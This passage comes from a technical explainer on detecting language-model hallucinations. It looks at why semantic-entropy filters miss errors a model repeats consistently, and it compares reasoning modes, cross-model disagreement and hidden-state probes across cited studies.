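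Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed in December 2025 that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were faithful to the original.

Weiss reconstructed the longer text by running several copies of the model at temperature 0 and keeping the wording that enough of them shared. Agreement at that setting is weaker evidence, because the model picks the most likely word every time, even if its probability is 51% and the next word's is 49%.

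Random sampling exposes this kind of uncertainty, especially in long passages. Suppose a model's most likely token has a 95% probability at every step, as it might in fluent invented prose. At temperature 1, the model has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of reproducing the most likely 200-token passage word for word. For memorized text with a 99.9% probability at every step, the chance is 82%. At temperature 0, the model would repeat both passages every time.

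Runs at temperature 0 sometimes differ because small rounding differences on the provider's computers can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Matching runs are therefore some evidence that there were few close ties. They cannot show that the text is accurate, since a model that has memorized a sentence slightly wrong will repeat the mistake in every run.

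## False answers with low entropy and good answers with high entropy

The main objection to entropy filters is that entropy measures how consistently a model answers, not whether the answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that states that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model names Sydney in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the filter passes the answer. If a model recommends a different good novel in each of ten samples, the entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and the filter withholds all of them.

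### The three premises of the filter

The argument for filtering by entropy has three premises:

- Wrong answers are mostly guesses, which a model makes because it lacks the fact.
- Guesses change from one sample to the next.
- Right answers stay the same.

If all three always held, entropy would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The cost of exceptions to the first premise is easy to calculate, because AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. If t is the share of wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, then

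AUROC = (1 − t) × AUROC for varying errors + t × AUROC for repeated errors

When every sample repeats the same error, the entropy is zero. No right answer can have lower entropy, so the AUROC for these repeated errors is at most 0.5. If t is the share of errors that are repeated, the overall AUROC is at most 1 − t/2, however many samples the system draws. In the data from Arana and colleagues, all five samples agreed on 40 of the 101 errors, so t is about 40% and the limit is 0.80.

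### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. The paper tested four open models on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since 15 samples with the same meaning have zero semantic entropy.

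They counted varying and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model can therefore be more accurate and still be harder to filter. For example, if a small model makes 60 varying errors and 20 self-consistent ones, the limit on AUROC is 0.88. If a larger model makes 20 of each, the limit is 0.75.

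The hardest case is a false belief that many people share. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions about common misconceptions. Cho and colleagues drew five answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and grouped them by meaning. The mean semantic entropy was 0.060 when the model was right and 0.115 when it was wrong. In nats, these values correspond to two answers split about 99 to 1 and 97.5 to 2.5, so the sampled answers nearly all agreed in meaning in both cases. The AUROC was 0.58, close to what Feng and colleagues found for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA.

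According to Cho and colleagues, this happens because a model learns a popular misconception from text that people wrote, just as it learns Shakespeare's birth year, and then gives the false answer most of the probability. Asking the model to judge its own answer fails for the same reason. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets. TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because they tend to produce confident errors, so the results on it are close to a worst case.

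### Errors that another wording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated errors by whether rewording the question could correct them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions. When a model answered incorrectly, they asked again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. The table shows how the errors divided with about ten rewordings per question.

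| Result of asking again | Ordinary instructions | "I don't know" also invited |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Always a wrong answer, never any doubt | 36% | 4% |
| No right answer, but doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

The 62% is only weak evidence against the premise that wrong answers come from missing knowledge, because a model can give one right answer in many attempts without knowing the fact. A model that guesses at random among ten plausible answers has a 65% chance of giving the right one at least once in ten attempts. Right answers were also rare in this group. Across 30 rewordings of each question, the median share answered correctly was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The most common answer across all the wordings would usually still be wrong.

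Inviting the model to say "I don't know" moved most of the persistent errors into the last row. A question goes in that row if the model expressed doubt on even one version of it, so the drop from 36% to 4% does not mean that a single instruction would stop nearly all of these errors.

The paper's terms conflict with those of Farquhar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if the model answers every version of the question wrongly and with no uncertainty, even if the wrong answers differ between versions. They call it a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one version correctly. The next table compares the two uses of "confabulation".

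| Behaviour of the model | Answer entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Sydney in every wording | Low | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Invents a new birth year each time | High | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives right and wrong protein variants to the same prompt | High | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats a wrong answer in one wording and the right one in another | Low in each wording, higher when pooled | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

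The 36% combines the first two rows, so it is not the share of errors that an entropy filter would miss. To find that share, researchers would also have to count how often the wrong answers were identical.

### Guesses that agree

Wrong guesses vary only if the model has several wrong answers to choose from. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two blind guesses that are both wrong match a third of the time. An open question about a date has many more possible wrong answers, so wrong guesses are less likely to match.

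Reasoning before answering also makes wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters and can run with reasoning switched on or off. Switching it changes neither the weights nor the training, so any difference comes from the reasoning itself. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

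C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and n_a is how many of them give the answer a. If six wrong answers split four to two, C is 14/30, or 0.47. If all six differ, C is zero.

| Problems (8-billion-parameter model) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| AIME, harder competition mathematics | 0.14 | 0.26 |
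| GPQA-Diamond, science with four options | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons, which covered both models and five sets of problems. The two modes fail on different problems, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Reasoning raised the figure in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems to count.

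Reasoning also prevented many errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. However, entropy is worse at finding the errors that remain when the model reasons.

Althoubi also cites an earlier study of GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond. When more than 80% of the samples for a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is uncertain because the study did not record the exact model versions. The study also found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the positions of the options rather than their content.

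### Right answers that vary

The third premise fails in two ways. A question can have several right answers, as Park and Cho's question about measuring the Hubble constant does. It can also be ambiguous, with a different right answer for each reading. Asked for the capital of Georgia, a model might answer "Tbilisi" six times and "Atlanta" four times. The entropy is 0.67 nats, although both answers are right, one for the country and the other for the American state.

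*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty measures, even in combination, do not distinguish this harmless spread from missing knowledge. The paper adds a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. A question about the number of lines in a sonnet has one answer, 14, so scattered answers are suspicious. Scattered answers are less worrying when the classifier marks a question as ambiguous. Error prediction using the classifier's labels often worked as well as or better than error prediction using the true labels. The classifier also helped with models fine-tuned to represent several plausible answers.

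*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) looks for the ambiguous part of a question by dividing the uncertainty among the question's parts. It does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total fairly among the players who produced it. In the capital example, most of the uncertainty should fall on the word "Georgia", so a system could ask the user which Georgia they mean. On two collections of ambiguous and clear questions, the total uncertainty was consistently higher for the ambiguous ones.

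Neither approach helps with Sydney, because the question is clear and the answers do not vary.

### Comparing one model with another

Splitting the uncertainty into two parts can help with repeated errors as well as varied right answers. In the formal split that Park and Cho use, the parts add up to a total:

total uncertainty = H(p) + average of Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each answer, q is the probability that another plausible version of the model gives to the same answer, and H(p) is the entropy of the model's answers. The second term, called the divergence, is zero if the versions agree exactly. Other versions of the weights are rarely available, so a different model can serve as a substitute. The invented cases below compare model A with model B.

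| Case | Model A | Model B | Entropy of A | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own mistake | Sydney 100% | Sydney 10%, Canberra 90% | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| Shared misconception | Sydney 100% | Sydney 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two good answers | 50% each | 50% each | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Guesses | 1846 and 1847, 50% each | 10% for each of those years, 80% for others | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Divergence correctly flags A's own mistake and passes the two good answers, while entropy gets both wrong. But divergence cannot detect the shared misconception, and it can raise a false alarm if one model always describes the distance ladder and the other always describes lensed quasars.

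*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested this kind of comparison on the 5% of answers with the lowest single-model uncertainty. Even among these, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The difference was smaller where the single model's answers already varied a lot, so a second model helps most when the first model's answers vary little and entropy misses the errors.

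How much it adds depends on how many errors the models share. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently made the same error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error too only 9.6% of the time. This suggests that most repeated errors on trivia and science questions are specific to one model rather than common human misconceptions. But the figure comes from one pair of models, and models probably more often share the kind of misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

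### Methods that read the model's internals

Researchers can train a probe on answers labeled right or wrong, so unlike entropy, it need not rely on consistency as a sign of truth. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. The simplest probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's hidden state into a probability that the token is part of an invented detail. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the network's layers.

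For Llama 3.3 70B on long answers, the probe with adapters had an AUROC of 0.90, the simple probe had 0.87, and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text had 0.71. On short trivia questions, the two probes had 0.98 and 0.95, and semantic entropy had 0.81. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, however, the simple probe (0.92) barely beat semantic entropy (0.91) and did worse than token entropy (0.94).

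Unlike sampling, these probes need access to a model's hidden states and a large set of labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 samples, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check the details in the long answers. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

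In return, the probe doesn't require repeated samples. It can also score text that another model wrote, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Someone who uses a closed commercial model could therefore try running its output through an open model with a probe. But even the best probe caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the researchers used probes to withhold answers, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant withholding about half of the correct answers.

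Repeated errors are not easy to find, even with labels for truth. The next table gives Tan and colleagues' AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Its probes were trained on questions from the same collection.

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe that also reads a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

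The probe loses accuracy on self-consistent errors but remains far better than entropy. Adding the second model recovers more than half of the loss.

Probes can fail on datasets they were not trained on. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes and at most 0.60 for semantic entropy. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the newer models. The probes scored answers that the researchers supplied, some of which the model might never have written, so their results are not directly comparable with those for entropy.

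Language can cause the same problem. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers based on a model's internals beat semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. But when they trained the classifiers only on English questions about capitals, the AUROC in the other languages was roughly a fifth to a third lower than in English. Training on all five languages removed most of the gap.

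### The reply that entropy is only for confabulations

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that Farquhar and colleagues proposed it only for detecting confabulations. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) likewise describes comparing samples as a principled way to detect confabulations, but one that cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

This defence is fair, but it leaves a narrower claim. Confabulations are by definition wrong answers that tend to change, so a measure of change detects them, as expected. For the filter to be useful, confabulations must also make up a large share of the model's errors, and right answers must rarely vary. Both conditions depend on the model and the questions, and anyone with a set of graded answers can check them.

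In the data from Arana and colleagues, most of the errors varied from one sample to the next. The results on model size and reasoning suggest that the share of errors that vary could shrink as models improve, although these results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Designers should avoid presenting answers that pass the filter as verified, because passing shows only that the model gives consistent answers.

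### What a repeated error does to each aggregate

Suppose item G has ten questions. On nine of them, the sampled answers split 5, 3, 2, which gives an entropy of 1.03 nats per question. On the tenth, the model gives the same false answer every time. The item's minimum entropy is therefore zero and its average is 0.93 nats. Both would be 1.03 if the answers to the tenth question had split the same way as the others. The repeated false answer makes the item look more reliable under both measures, but it determines the minimum and lowers the average only slightly.

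A search by minimum entropy can return mostly false leads even when the model rarely repeats a false answer. Suppose that for 5 items out of 100, the model always gives the same true answer to one question and varies its answers to the rest. The other 95 items have no such true answer, but each of their ten questions has a 1% chance of getting the same false answer every time. About nine of these items will then have a minimum entropy of zero, so about nine of the 14 items that the search finds will be false leads.

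The remedies for chance agreement do not catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. The falsehood will still appear in more samples and in a fresh retest, and unlike an oracle's default answer, it can be specific to the item. Asking a second model is more promising, and ranking by minimum entropy requires only one check per item. If the second model shared a tenth of the falsehoods and confirmed all the true answers, about one false lead would remain alongside the five real finds.

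Averaging reduces the effect of a single false answer with low entropy, but it doesn't help when a group of related answers is false. For example, a model that confuses a minor poet with a better-known namesake may give the namesake's birth year, birthplace and publisher in every sample. The entropy of each answer is then zero, so the errors can't be detected from either the average or the minimum.
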